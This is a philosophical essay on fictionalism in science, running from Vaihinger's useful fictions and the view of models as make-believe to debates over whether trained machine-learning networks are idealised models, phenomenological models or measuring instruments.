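Vaihinger counted the atom among the full fictions and mentioned it about 260 times. He had in mind atoms that were centres of force with no size, and he thought it absurd that such things could add up to something with size. But he also thought that the chemistry and physics of his day could not do without them. In his view, the opponents of atomism had shown that atoms could not exist but were wrong to conclude that scientists should stop using them. He thought its defenders were wrong to infer that atoms existed from the usefulness they had demonstrated.

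This verdict was already out of date when Vaihinger published it. Podnieks notes that the book never mentions electrons or the researchers who discovered radioactivity. In 1909, two years before the book came out, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at thin gold foil, and about one particle in 20,000 was deflected by an average of 90 degrees. J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model, in which electrons are embedded in a sphere of positive charge, could not account for this. Ernest Rutherford inferred from the results that the atom has a small, massive nucleus.

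Suárez uses these cases to distinguish models of the ether, which describe something that does not exist, from the plum pudding model, which falsely describes something that does. Vaihinger does not make this distinction in his verdict on the atom. The plum pudding model was still useful, because it helped Thomson argue that cathode rays are streams of particles and helped Rutherford see which assumption was wrong. Physicists can therefore use a fictional model of an atom without the atom itself being a fiction. Ian Hacking later argued that they may believe in such things once they can manipulate them. Vaihinger himself left open the possibility that atoms are real, and Podnieks thinks he would have accepted them if someone had shown that nothing else could explain how matter behaves.

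### Why a falsehood should work

Vaihinger saw that his theory had to explain why reasoning with a falsified picture of reality gives the right practical results. He answered that nature follows fixed laws and that thought adapts to them. People try out many ideas, drop the ones that serve them badly and keep the rest. He even said that what we call truth is only the product of this selection. Like van Fraassen's appeal to selection, this explains why scientists have useful fictions but not what makes any particular fiction useful.

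A better answer for many semi-fictions is that the properties they neglect hardly affect the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the success of planetary motion calculations this way. The solar system behaves almost as it would if the planets were points. A realist can welcome this explanation, because it means the model works by being right about the masses and distances, which matter most.

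Other semi-fictions succeed for less reassuring reasons. Suárez describes the models that astrophysicists use to infer what happens inside a star from its brightness, surface temperature and other observable features. The models treat each star as if it were alone in space, which is a small gravitational error, since the nearest star to the sun is about 4.3 light years away. They also give every star the sun's composition, 70% hydrogen and 30% helium, although small differences can have an important effect on a star's brightness and lifetime. Astrophysicists can ignore these differences because they adjust other parameters in the models to match what they observe.

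The same models assume that heat moves through a star only as radiation, even though huge flows of hot gas also carry it during periods of heavy hydrogen burning. Nobody can observe the inside of a star, so the only justification for this assumption is that the models' predictions for the surface are correct. A good fit alone therefore does not show whether a model's errors are small or whether someone has adjusted the model to make up for them.

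Full fictions are harder to explain, because in standard modern logic anything follows from a contradiction. If a geometer may assume that a circle is a polygon, the assumption supports a wrong formula for the area just as well as the right one. One reply is that this principle was often rejected in the logic Vaihinger learned, and some philosophers now think that we can reason sensibly from impossible assumptions. For example, "If Fermat's last theorem were false, no argument for it would be sound" seems true, while "If Fermat's last theorem were false, Andrew Wiles would deserve eternal fame" seems false, because Wiles is famous for proving the theorem.

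Anthony Appiah finds such statements unintelligible. He suggests that the useful contradictions lie between models. Scientists use one model for one purpose and an incompatible model for another, and they need skill to know which inferences not to draw. But Vaihinger thought that the idea of an atom contradicted itself, not that it clashed with another model of matter. Arthur Fine reads Vaihinger as needing no general answer, because he wanted only to show that scientists do make good use of contradictory ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Vaihinger promised to explain how and why such ideas are useful.

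The most convincing reply is that the contradictions were avoidable. Podnieks argues that they come from using an old concept in a new setting while keeping all its old associations. For example, an atom with mass but no size would have infinite density, but a physicist can decline to apply the concept of density to points. Einstein made a similar argument in a 1919 letter to Vaihinger, saying he could see no contradiction in the concept of a point when it is used within its own system.

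The circle supports this reply. A mathematician can draw ordinary polygons inside a circle of radius 1 and keep adding sides, instead of imagining a polygon with infinitely many sides. A regular polygon with 6 sides has an area of 2.598, one with 96 sides has an area of 3.139, and with enough sides the area comes as close to $\pi$ as desired. Vaihinger knew about this method of limits and dismissed it as hopeless, but mathematicians accept it, and it shows why reasoning with the impossible polygon gives the right answer. Here, as with the planets, the fiction works because of something true that underlies it. Vaihinger's practical point still holds, since the false version may be quicker to use, but his claim that thought cannot do without contradictions is weakened.

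### A philosopher of modelling

By the late twentieth century, philosophers mostly used Vaihinger's name to deride opponents of realism. Fine defended him in 1993, arguing that scientists since the Second World War have seen their work as building useful models, and that researchers in every field routinely treat things as if they were something else. Fine called Vaihinger "the preeminent twentieth-century philosopher of modeling" (quoted in Podnieks). In *Fictionalism* (1998), Fine presents the position as a consequence of instrumentalism, with the added claim that science often relies on useful fictions. Fine is right that such modelling is common, but this does not count against realism, because a realist can accept that scientists use idealised models and still believe that the things they model exist.

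Podnieks checks the claim about modelling against Vaihinger's text, defining a model as anything people use in place of something else for some purpose. Vaihinger described fictions as substitutes for reality and thought that much of our thinking consists in making them. Yet he used the word "model" in the relevant sense only once, and most of his fictions do not stand in for any particular target. Ptolemy's astronomy stands in for the heavens, but infinitesimals and the concept of cause are tools for building models, and Vaihinger did not separate such tools from the models people build with them. Podnieks therefore credits him with an almost complete philosophy of modelling.

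Since the contradictions are avoidable, he also proposes replacing the division between semi-fictions and full fictions with one between fictions about what we can observe, such as Smith's self-interested traders, and fictions about what we cannot, such as atoms. This brings the theory close to van Fraassen's, which also distinguishes the observable from the unobservable.

### Models as make-believe

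More recently, Roman Frigg has compared scientific models with the characters in novels. Friend (2019), in *The Fictional Character of Scientific Models*, mentions Vaihinger and Nancy Cartwright, who called models works of fiction in 1983, as forerunners of this comparison. Vaihinger held that atoms themselves were fictions, whereas on the modern view the model is the fiction and its target may be real.

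In *Models and Fictions in Science*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) starts from the puzzle that scientists want to understand the empirical world but often spend their time on things they know are not in it, such as frictionless planes and infinitely large populations. In earlier work he called these "imagined concrete things", meaning they would be concrete if they were real. Arnon Levy, in *Models, Fiction and the Imagination*, compares them to Sherlock Holmes and Middle Earth.

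Several supporters of the fiction view, including Frigg and Adam Toon, rely on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. In one of Walton's examples, children pretend that every tree stump is a bear. The stumps are props, and the rules of the game specify what the children should imagine when they see one, for instance that the bear is the same colour as the stump. On the fiction view, the equations of a model are also props. They might require a physicist to imagine a pendulum of a certain length that swings without friction. The rules of mathematics and physics then determine how long each swing takes, although the description doesn't state it. This explains how scientists can make discoveries and mistakes about something imaginary.

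Supporters disagree about what the physicist imagines. On the indirect account, which Frigg favours, the physicist imagines an ideal pendulum and then compares it with the one in the clock. This fits how scientists talk, but it requires an explanation of what the ideal pendulum is. It might be a merely possible object, but some models describe impossible things. It might instead be an abstract object that the modeller creates, but critics doubt that such an object could guide research.

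Toon and Levy avoid the problem with a direct account, in which the only pendulum is the one in the clock and the physicist imagines that it has no friction. In an example Levy borrows from Walton, someone who asks where Crotone is may hear that it is on the arch of the Italian boot. The listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns something true about Italy. But Frigg and James Nguyen object that the direct account cannot handle models with no target. A model of the ether, for example, cannot be a way of imagining the real ether.

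### Fiction and realism

Ronald Giere was perhaps the harshest critic of the comparison between models and fiction. According to Levy, he held that the two have different functions in society and culture. Scientists build models to represent parts of the world, so it counts against a model of the solar system if the planets do not move as it predicts, whereas it does not count against Thomas Mann's *The Magic Mountain* that its hero never stayed in a sanatorium near Davos. Giere also feared that talk of fiction would help the Intelligent Design movement, which rejects evolution, but that worry concerns how people might use the view rather than whether it is true.

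Levy notes that fiction does not have to be false. A historical novel may be largely accurate, but it is still fiction because its author's primary aim is not to describe reality. This removes a misunderstanding, but Giere's main point stands, since a scientist usually imagines a frictionless pendulum to learn about real ones.

Weinert (2017), in *Hypothetical, not Fictional Worlds*, adds that scientists can de-idealise a model but not a novel. A physicist can add friction to a model of a pendulum, then the weight of the string, and each addition brings the model closer to a real clock. This is a good objection to comparing models with novels, but it has less force against Vaihinger, who expected better assumptions to replace semi-fictions in time.

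Fictions also conflict with realism more generally, because realists think that scientific claims should be true, while people who make up fictions are not bound by the truth. In *Models, Fictions & Realism*, Levy argues that this conflict can be removed in two ways, each pairing a notion of fiction with a matching version of realism. On the indirect account, the model is an imaginary pendulum, and a realist can say that it resembles the real one in the respects that matter. On the direct account, the model is a way of imagining the real pendulum, and a realist can say that it conveys something true, just as the boot does about Crotone. But the realist still has to say which respects matter, or which truth the model conveys, and calling the model a fiction does not settle that.

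## Machine-learning models as idealised or phenomenological models

A physicist who leaves friction out of a pendulum model knows exactly what is false in it. Trained networks also contain falsehoods, and Emily Sullivan argues in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that scientists should judge these falsehoods as they judge those in toy models, which are extremely simple and highly idealised but still about something real. A network with millions of weights is hardly simple, so Sullivan claims only that it functions like a toy model. It contains many idealisations, scientists use it to learn about a real target, and it raises the same puzzle of how they can learn about that target from something so unlike it.

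### Schelling's checkerboard

Sullivan's main comparison in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) is with a model that Thomas Schelling published in 1971 to study why so many cities are racially segregated. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races, and left some squares empty for vacant houses. In Sullivan's account of the rule, a coin stays put if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if three of them match it (37.5%) and moves if only two do (25%). When no coin has to move, the board is segregated, even though the rule never required a majority of any coin's neighbours to be of its own kind.

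Schelling's board differs from any real city in that moving is free, anyone can take any vacant house, there is no institutional racism, and people care only about how many of their neighbours belong to their own group. Sullivan argues that the model can still show how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. To explain why a particular city is segregated, a researcher also needs evidence that its residents move for this reason. If institutional racism had caused all the segregation in real cities, the model would produce the same result but explain none of that segregation.

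Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for cases where too little scientific and empirical support connects a model to its target. Link uncertainty was high when Schelling published his model. It fell somewhat two decades later, when studies by Clark gave limited evidence that preferences of this kind contribute to segregation.

She argues that people can learn from Schelling's model without following coin 267 around the board or knowing whether the board is made of wood or software. Likewise, she argues, the main obstacle to understanding a disease with an opaque network is link uncertainty, not scientists' ignorance of the network's inner workings. Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, distinguish the claim that understanding a phenomenon with a network requires a suitable link between the two from the claim that it requires no better understanding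 of the network itself than people have now.

The claim about the link is easy to accept, but the claim about the network is doubtful. Users of Schelling's model know the rule that moves the coins, and they go on to test that rule in real cities. Sullivan concedes that the model would explain nothing if people could see only the mixed board at the start and the segregated board at the end. But she argues that networks are less opaque than that, because their builders know the training process and can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Her argument therefore depends heavily on how much those maps reveal.

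Sullivan's example of an opaque medical model is Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the records of over 700,000 patients. They tested its predictions for 76,214 patients and 78 conditions, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, and it improved predictive accuracy by 15%. Sullivan says the model explains how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from past medical records. This is a weaker result than Schelling's, because his model offers a possible cause of segregation, while Deep Patient shows that prediction is possible without suggesting any cause of schizophrenia.

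### Idealisations in the making of a classifier

Sullivan lists six points at which idealisations can enter machine learning, from the design of a network to attempts to explain its output. Her main example is a melanoma classifier that Esteva and colleagues published in 2017, which reportedly identified melanomas better than dermatologists did. Software shrinks a photograph of a mole to 299 by 299 pixels, the size the network requires, and records each pixel as three numbers for its red, green and blue. The network calculates a classification from the resulting 268,203 numbers. Shrinking the photograph is an idealisation in the choice and preparation of data, since it treats the mole as if it had no detail finer than a pixel.

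A network's architecture, or layout, can also involve idealisation. Sullivan says that a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, assumes that its inputs are causally independent, and that more sophisticated designs, such as transformers, relax this assumption. The inputs in the hospital's pneumonia records are not causally independent, because an infection affects both temperature and blood results. But a fully connected network can still learn that a high temperature matters more when a blood result is also high. It leaves out how the inputs affect one another, which is different from falsely treating them as independent.

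Training introduces an idealisation when it stops at a local minimum, a group of settings that no small change would improve although better settings exist elsewhere. The trained network may then idealise by using proxies, signs that accompany a disease without being part of it. *More than skin deep* (2024), from the Allen School, describes an audit of melanoma classifiers by researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington. The audit found that darker images and cooler colours, which reflect the photograph's lighting rather than the mole, influenced one classifier's output.

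Another idealisation arises when people apply a network to cases unlike those in its training data, for example when a clinic with different cameras adopts the melanoma classifier. The last item on Sullivan's list concerns methods for explaining a network's output. One method takes a photograph, changes it slightly in many ways, and fits a linear formula to the resulting outputs. The formula is roughly right for very similar photographs and wrong for most others.

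These six items differ more than they appear to in the list. Sullivan accepts that not every mathematical step is an idealisation, and that whether a step is one depends on how its result relates to the target. By that test, shrinking the photograph is clearly an idealisation. A local minimum means that the search for good settings fell short, which need not introduce any falsehood about moles. The linear formula is a false description of the network rather than of moles.

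### Resized photographs and the interpretive account

In *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context* (2023), Elay Shech and Michael Tamir object that shrinking the photographs makes the data unlike both the original images and the skin, which can undermine the claim that the classifier represents melanoma. Sullivan replies that they assume a model must resemble its target. She prefers James Nguyen's interpretive account, on which a model represents its target if we can use a key to translate facts about the model into true claims about the target.

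For Schelling's model, the key turns the fact that the board always ends up segregated into the claim that a city is susceptible to segregation if its residents have even a weak preference about their neighbours' race. This claim is less certain and less specific than the fact about the board, so it can be true of real cities. Nguyen also compares an ordinary photograph of Barack Obama with a colour-inverted version. The inverted picture looks much less like Obama, but anyone who knows about the inversion can draw the same conclusions from it.

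Sullivan thinks the classifier needs a key with two steps. First, an interpretability method converts the network's weights into features people can understand, such as a map of the areas that most affected the output. Then a rule turns those features into a claim about skin, for instance that certain differences in pigmentation may be signs of melanoma.

She is right that a lack of resemblance does not by itself prevent representation. But shrinking a photograph, unlike inverting its colours, destroys information. If inversion replaces each brightness $v$ with $255 - v$, repeating it restores the original. Suppose instead that software shrinks a photograph by averaging blocks of sixteen pixels. A block with eight pixels of brightness 40 and eight of brightness 200 becomes a single pixel of 120, and so does a block that was 120 throughout. No key can recover the original block from that pixel.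 The small image can still represent the mole, but it supports fewer conclusions about it, and only evidence about melanomas can show whether the missing detail matters.

Finding the right key is a harder problem. Sullivan admits that nobody may know the right key for a given network, and that the interpretability methods might mislead. For the audited classifier, a key that translated "dark images raise the score" into "dark skin is a sign of melanoma" could easily produce a false claim. To choose a better key, researchers would already have to know that the darkness came from the lighting. Nguyen's account explains what it would mean for the network to represent melanoma, but researchers have to study skin to get evidence that it does.

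### When an idealisation fails

For readers who reject Nguyen's account, Sullivan offers an alternative that does not depend on representation. She proposes that a complex or opaque model fails to give understanding when one of its idealisations fails. She leaves a full account of failure for later work but mentions several standards philosophers have used to explain why idealisations succeed. By one standard, an idealisation succeeds if the model predicts well. By another, which she takes from Michael Strevens, it succeeds if it distorts only what makes no difference to the phenomenon.

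A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose that photographs of melanomas came out darker than photographs of harmless moles in every clinic, perhaps because doctors used a different lamp for worrying cases. A classifier that relied on darkness would predict well but fail Strevens's standard, because it would represent the lamp as making a difference to whether a mole is malignant. A clinic that only wants to sort photographs might accept the classifier, but a researcher who wants to understand melanoma should not. Sullivan's proposal is therefore largely uninformative until someone chooses a standard, and the choice depends on what the model is for.

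Link uncertainty has a similar ambiguity. Shech and Tamir distinguish failures of the empirical connection between model and target from failures of representation. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, largely accepts the distinction and gives an example. A network that accurately predicted deaths from pneumonia classified patients with asthma as low-risk because of the treatment hospitals were already giving them. The association was real, so the model had an empirical link to the world. But researchers also wanted help planning treatment, and the model did not represent what they needed to know for that purpose.

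### Hidden units

Duede also concludes that networks are highly idealised, but his argument rests on what people are entitled to say about their internal parts. He places models on a scale. At the fine-grained end, most of a model's parts have a meaning in terms of the target, as the variables in a linear regression do. The lattice gas automaton, which physicists have used to simulate fluids with little computation, is at the other end. In it, time moves in steps and everything happens at points on a two-dimensional grid. The model can reproduce large-scale patterns of flow, but its grid is very different from the structure of water.

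To place a network on his scale, Duede asks whether anything justifies giving meanings to the hidden units between its labelled inputs and outputs. One obvious candidate is a saliency map, which for a photograph of an eagle might highlight the beak, the eyes and the white head. Duede argues that the map shows which pixels affect the output but not how beaks relate to being an eagle, so it does not establish that the network has learned what eagles look like. Other networks have relied on the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. Even when a map highlights the right areas, the inactive units may matter just as much to the result. This weakens Sullivan's case because she uses such maps to show that people know enough about how a network works.

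Another argument for meaningful hidden units is that each layer combines the results of the previous one, so edges might become shapes and shapes become objects. Duede replies by comparing a later layer to a photograph of a painting of an orchard. The photograph may preserve information about the orchard, but he says it represents the painting. Likewise, a later layer would at most represent an earlier one. This reply is unconvincing because someone could use the photograph to learn how the trees were planted, just as a traveller can find the way with a photograph of a map.

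His argument about distributed representation is better. If every unit helps to encode everything, adding one example to the training data, or just training again, can change what each unit contributes. We then have little reason to expect any single unit to have a stable meaning, though a pattern spread across many units might.

Duede shows that no one has justified reading hidden units as facts about the target. He does not show that they correspond to nothing, and he says himself that opacity cannot settle the question. It also does not quite follow that networks are idealised in the way the lattice gas is. The lattice gas describes fluids falsely, in ways its users can specify. If no one has given the hidden units a meaning, they do not describe the target at all, even falsely.

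### Link or mechanism

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Sara Pernille Jensen (2026) rejects the comparison with toy models and argues that networks are phenomenological models, which capture regularities in data without stating the mechanism that produces them. In Jensen's view, Sullivan overstates how much networks explain and misidentifies what they lack. Jensen holds that networks already have an empirical basis, but that nobody knows which causal mechanisms lie behind the dependencies they detect, a problem she calls mechanism uncertainty.

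The contrast with Schelling supports Jensen. Schelling's checkerboard specifies a mechanism in full but contains no data about any city, so it lacked a link to real cities. The melanoma classifier's builders fitted it to photographs of real moles, but it includes no mechanism. The two problems also require different work from researchers. Schelling's readers knew which cause to look for in real cities, whereas a dermatologist with an accurate classifier still has to find a cause to test. More photographs of the same kind may not help. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that when models learn from many indirect measurements, many incompatible mechanisms typically fit the observed relationships about equally well.

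Sullivan could reply that her term "link uncertainty" already covers this, because she wants evidence that the dependencies in the model also operate in the target. To that extent the dispute is about words. Jensen's term is still more useful for a well-tested network, since it specifies which evidence is missing. But the audited classifier shows that we cannot assume the link either. A dependency between lighting and diagnosis may hold only in one collection of photographs, in which case there is no mechanism in the skin to look for.

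### How much theory goes in

Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2026), in *Machine learning and theory-ladenness*, also compare networks with phenomenological models. They identify four features that philosophers commonly attribute to such models, all of which trained networks share. The builders of a phenomenological model start from measurements, describe them in a convenient mathematical form without proposing an underlying structure, adjust that form without guidance from theory, and use the result to predict rather than explain.

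The SIR model of epidemics shows what the alternative looks like. It divides a population of $N$ people into those who are susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and removed by recovery or death ($R$). In its standard form,

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

where $\beta$ measures how fast the infection spreads and $\gamma$ how fast infected people recover or die. In a town of 1,000 with 10 people infected and 990 susceptible, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ give about three new infections a day and one removal. Every term stands for something that happens to people. Termine and colleagues point out that theory about infectious disease determines the equations, and that data serve mainly to estimate $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

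Building a network requires no such theory. Termine and colleagues imagine a network trained to detect signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. To make it detect arthritis, an engineer could retrain it on knee scans and perhaps adjust a few settings for image resolution, without knowing anything about knees. They call this theory-indifference. Older methods needed expertise because researchers had to choose features such as cortical thickness by hand, but deep networks can extract features directly from the images.

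Theory can still enter through the data. The people who assemble a medical dataset decide what to measure and what to call it, and those decisions carry over into the network. Termine and colleagues call this theory-infection. They also agree that scientists need theory to use a finished network. This narrows their disagreement with Andrews (2023), who argues in *The Devil in the Data* that machine learning in science is necessarily theory-laden. The two sides still disagree about whether building the model requires theory. Termine and colleagues say that theory sometimes helps but is not necessary.

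Termine and colleagues claim that accurate networks can be built without theory. AlphaFold, which has built-in knowledge of proteins, is an awkward case for them, and they treat it as an exception. It is consistent with their claim, but the claim does not imply that an engineer could do equally well without theory on every problem. Theory may have improved the results for protein structure.

### Which of these are fictions?

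Sullivan ends her paper by asking whether machine-learning models are more than "mathematized science fiction", but neither she nor Duede tests them against Vaihinger's marks of a fiction. In his account, the user of a fiction knows that it conflicts with reality, keeps it because it serves a purpose, and removes it before the reasoning ends. Applying these marks to machine-learning models extends his theory to a case he never considered.

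Schelling's model meets these conditions. He knew that moving house is not free, but assuming that it was kept the model simple, and the assumption does not appear in the conclusion that real cities are susceptible to segregation. The shrunken photograph also meets them, because engineers know that moles have finer detail and ignore it to make the calculation manageable. The linear formula that explains a network's output meets them too, although it is a fiction about the network and not about the disease.

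The assumption that new patients resemble old ones can be a fiction or a hypothesis. A hospital that checks it against new cases treats it as a hypothesis. If the hospital knows that its new patients differ from the old ones but uses the network anyway because the results are still good enough, it treats the assumption as a fiction.

The classifier's dependence on lighting is an error, not a fiction. Its users did not know about it before the audit, and discovering it did not make it a fiction, because it serves no purpose that a doctor would endorse. DeGrave, one of the auditors, describes such dependencies as spurious associations that should not influence clinical decisions. A network may contain many errors of this kind that nobody has found.

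The hidden units are not fictions in Vaihinger's sense, because fictions must first be assumptions, and leaving a unit without a meaning assumes nothing about melanoma. On Jensen's view, the network also involves no assumption about the mechanism of the disease, and so no claim about it that could be false. A researcher who proposes that some pattern in the network corresponds to a real cause has put forward a hypothesis. Until then, the trained hidden units are neither fictions nor hypotheses, and some philosophers doubt that a network is a model at all.

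## Machine-learning models as instruments and tools

An instrumentalist would set that doubt aside and ask what a network is good for. People can use a network to forecast share prices, find burnt fields or choose a protein to test without settling whether it represents anything. But the instrumentalist still has to explain which results count and what a tool's success allows people to conclude about the world.

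### Prediction without a theory

*Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (Hooker and Hooker, 2018) uses the term "naked prediction" for numerical predictions that come without any account of what exists. For example, a network trained on the positions of planets outputs further positions without specifying any forces or masses. Naked prediction is often the only kind available, because many systems are too complex to model and many datasets are too large for anyone to take in. Hooker and Hooker therefore ask whether science needs interpretable theories at all. They propose that any further aim of science should add something valuable that prediction does not already provide.

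Most of the candidates they consider fail this test. One is that theories transfer to new systems. Once physicists know the force that holds our solar system together, they can apply that knowledge to any other. The anti-realist replies that the right relation between inputs and outputs would always work just as well in practice. But this assumes that someone already has the relation for the new system. A network has to learn it from records of that system or similar ones, whereas astronomers can use the law of gravity before they have such records.

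Theories also tell physicists what is possible and what is necessary. Hooker and Hooker think this might matter for systems that undergo bifurcation, a sudden change in the form of their behaviour, as when a column buckles under a growing load. Tiny differences can decide how such a system changes, and computers round off numbers, so a network might never describe these changes accurately. They do not regard the argument as final. It is weak, because physicists also solve their equations on computers that round.

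Hooker and Hooker then imagine that Newton could not work out the law of gravity but had a network trained on astronomical data. By comparing its internal states for different planets and moons, he would probably have found no inverse-square law, only hundreds of pages of numerical relationships that the network could use and he could not. They wonder what to make of a Martian who was comfortable with those pages. If the Martian has an interpretable model, then "interpretable" may mean little more than "convenient for creatures like us".

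They still find realism compelling because people value knowing what the world consists of for its own sake. That is a good reason to want true theories, but it is no reason to believe that a successful network contains one.

### Judging a model by its outputs

Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher who has worked on brain imaging, makes a more practical case in *Revisiting models and uncertainty with AI*, arguing that scientists should judge models more by their predictions than by their ingredients. Scientists commonly build a statistical model from assumptions about a mechanism, fit it to data and draw conclusions from the fitted parameters. Varoquaux objects that this reasoning loses its rigour when the model has the wrong ingredients, and that even experts often cannot choose the right ones. He cites a study in which 70 teams analysed the same brain-imaging data and reached qualitatively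 different findings. He concludes that the only strong evidence for a model is that it generalises well.

One of his examples is Kepler, who lacked the modern concepts of force and acceleration but found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's longest diameter. The orbit of Mars is 1.524 times as wide as the earth's, so a year on Mars should last $\sqrt{1.524^3} \approx 1.88$ earth years, which is correct. This regularity later helped Newton. By contrast, nineteenth-century astronomers who trusted Newton's theory proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Some reported seeing Vulcan, although it does not exist. But Le Verrier found Neptune by the same kind of reasoning. The two cases show that a theory's ingredients can mislead, but they give no reason to do without them.

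People who judge a model by its outputs also have to choose the right check. A network is calibrated if, for instance, 60% of the patients to whom it gives a 60% chance of recovery recover. Varoquaux points out that those patients might fall into two groups, one in which everyone recovers and another in which only 20% do. If the groups are the same size, the average is 60%, but the prediction is badly wrong for every patient. He also warns that a better predictor can be a worse guide to the effects of treatment.

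### Networks as measuring instruments

In *Are the AI models used in science really models?*, Moev (2026) examines economics and concludes that a network may have more in common with a thermometer than with a theory if only the outputs matter. Sullivan compares networks to toy models because she thinks both provide how-possibly explanations, but Moev finds that economists use deep networks for other purposes, mainly to predict and measure.

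In one study of almost 30,000 stocks from 1957 to 2016, which used over 900 predictors, deep networks and tree-based models forecast returns much better than linear models did. But economists more often want to know the effect of a policy, and a network can help with that by measuring something nobody has recorded.

Moev's main case is a randomised trial by Kelsey Jack and colleagues in India, where many farmers burn crop residue to clear their fields for the next crop. The smoke is a major source of air pollution. The economists offered one group of farmers money after the harvest if they had not burnt their fields. They paid another group part of the money in advance and a control group nothing. Inspectors could not check every field, because they did not know when each farmer would harvest and the marks of a fire almost disappear within days. The economists therefore trained a random forest,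 a model that combines many decision trees, to detect burn scars in satellite images. They acknowledged that a deep network could have done the same job. Part-payment in advance reduced burning, but payment only after the harvest did not.

To interpret the case, Moev uses Eran Tal's distinction between an instrument's indication, such as the height of the mercury in a thermometer, and the measurement outcome, such as the temperature of the liquid. Scientists need a model to infer the outcome from the indication. In the trial, the indication is the output "burn scar". It becomes a measurement of crop burning only if the economists assume that the farmer, and nothing else, caused the scar. Moev concludes that the network is the instrument and that the model lies in these assumptions. In most sciences, Moev argues, networks are not models. They provide pragmatic understanding, the ability to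 analyse or intervene on a system to achieve one's aims, but do not explain why the system behaves as it does.

Part of this argument depends on separating methods from their results. Averaging a sample of heights is a method, while the average is a data model, an arrangement of data that represents something. Moev classes networks as methods. This is true of the training procedure, which anyone can describe before seeing any data, but the trained network, like the average, is the result of applying a method to data. People use the trained network to process new images, but astronomers likewise use Kepler's fitted ellipses to predict a planet's position, and Moev counts those ellipses as data models.

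### Contact with the thing measured

In *Models* (2025), a paper on mathematical models and computer simulations, Florian Boge sets a stricter condition for measurement. He argues that a device measures a system only if changes in the system cause changes in the device. He imagines a clairvoyant physicist who knows in advance what state a system will be in and sets a dial to match. Although the dial is always right, it doesn't measure the system, because the system's state doesn't cause the dial's setting. A simulation also fails the condition, because any surprise in its output comes from the model or the computer, never from the system being simulated. Boge calls models cognitive instruments, meaning that people reason with them and gain understanding from them even when they are partly false.

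Boge does not discuss trained networks, but his condition separates Moev's two examples. A fire changes the field, which changes the satellite image, which changes the network's output, so the satellite and the network together meet the condition. Boge might, however, count only the raw image as the instrument's reading and treat the rest as inference. The share forecasts fail the condition. Moev calls a share's future return the measurement outcome, but a future return cannot cause a present output, so the network predicts the return rather than measuring it.

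Neural networks also do not fit easily among Boge's cognitive instruments. An engineer can understand the ideal gas law and use it to reason about pressure and volume, despite its inaccuracies, but nobody can reason this way with a million weights.

### What a learned instrument measures

Causal contact does not settle which quantity an instrument measures. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, proposes a test called measurement stability. Suppose that the same learning process, with routine variations such as new data or different sensors, could have produced the measurement functions $m_1$ and $m_2$. In simplified notation, the measurement is stable if

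$$m_1(o, c) \approx m_2(o, c)$$

for every such pair of functions, every observation $o$ and every context $c$ in which the quantity itself keeps its meaning.

Accuracy does not guarantee stability. One learned thermometer might read 12° when the temperature is 10° and 28° when it is 30°, while another reads 8° and 32°. Both would have a mean squared error of 4, but when the temperature rises from 10° to 30°, the first thermometer's reading would rise by 16° and the second's by 24°.

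Žliobaitė found a real case of this kind with air-quality data. She trained two linear models to infer temperature from partly different sets of sensors and tested them on a later period. The models had similar errors, calibration and robustness to added noise, but the gap between their estimates varied systematically with the temperature. She argues that such outputs are only "predictive proxies", not measurements, though they may still be useful for prediction.

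Her conclusion may be too strong for this example, because the dataset includes the true temperature, so a researcher could find out which model is wrong and where. Both models used absolute and relative humidity, which together determine the temperature through a known nonlinear formula. A linear model cannot express that formula, so better physics might have removed the disagreement. Agreement between models would not show that they are right, since networks trained on the same faulty records can all make the same mistake.

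A machine-learning model used as an instrument has to be calibrated before we can tell what its readings mean. Philosophers of measurement speak of coordinating an instrument's readings with a quantity, and Jensen and Stoll (2026) discuss this for machine learning in *Coordinating Machine Learning Models for Measurement*. A thermometer maker can mark the mercury's level in melting ice and boiling water, and rely on mercury expanding steadily in between. Nobody knows as well how a network will behave between the cases people have tested it on.

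Learned calibrations also depend on the examples used in training, which physicists call prior dependence. Suppose temperatures in a town follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a sensor adds random error with variance $\tau^2$. Under squared error, the best estimate of the temperature $T$ from a sensor reading $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid r] = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,(r - \mu)$$

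If the two variances are equal, the estimate lies halfway between the reading and the town's average. When the sensor reads 20°, a network trained in a town with an average of 10° outputs 15°, and one trained in a town with an average of 30° outputs 25°. Each is the best possible predictor in its own town, but used side by side they would give two temperatures for the same air. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, argues that when instruments learn, this kind of uncertainty helps determine what counts as a measurement outcome.

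Economists can reduce the problem by checking a random sample of cases by hand. Suppose a satellite model detects 80% of burnt fields but also flags 10% of unburnt ones. If a policy cuts burning from 50% of fields to 40%, the share of fields the model flags will fall from 45% to 38%. With enough hand-checked fields, the economists can estimate both error rates and recover the true fall of 10 points. But they have to check fields in each group, because farmers who want the payment might burn in ways that are harder to see from space.

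### Building theory into the design

Kieval agrees that most networks do not represent their targets, but he thinks better design can change this. He has in mind generic networks, whose builders apply a standard design with little regard for the subject. On demanding accounts of representation, scientists must map parts of the model onto parts of the target. Users of a generic network skip this mapping and just read its output and draw a conclusion about the target.

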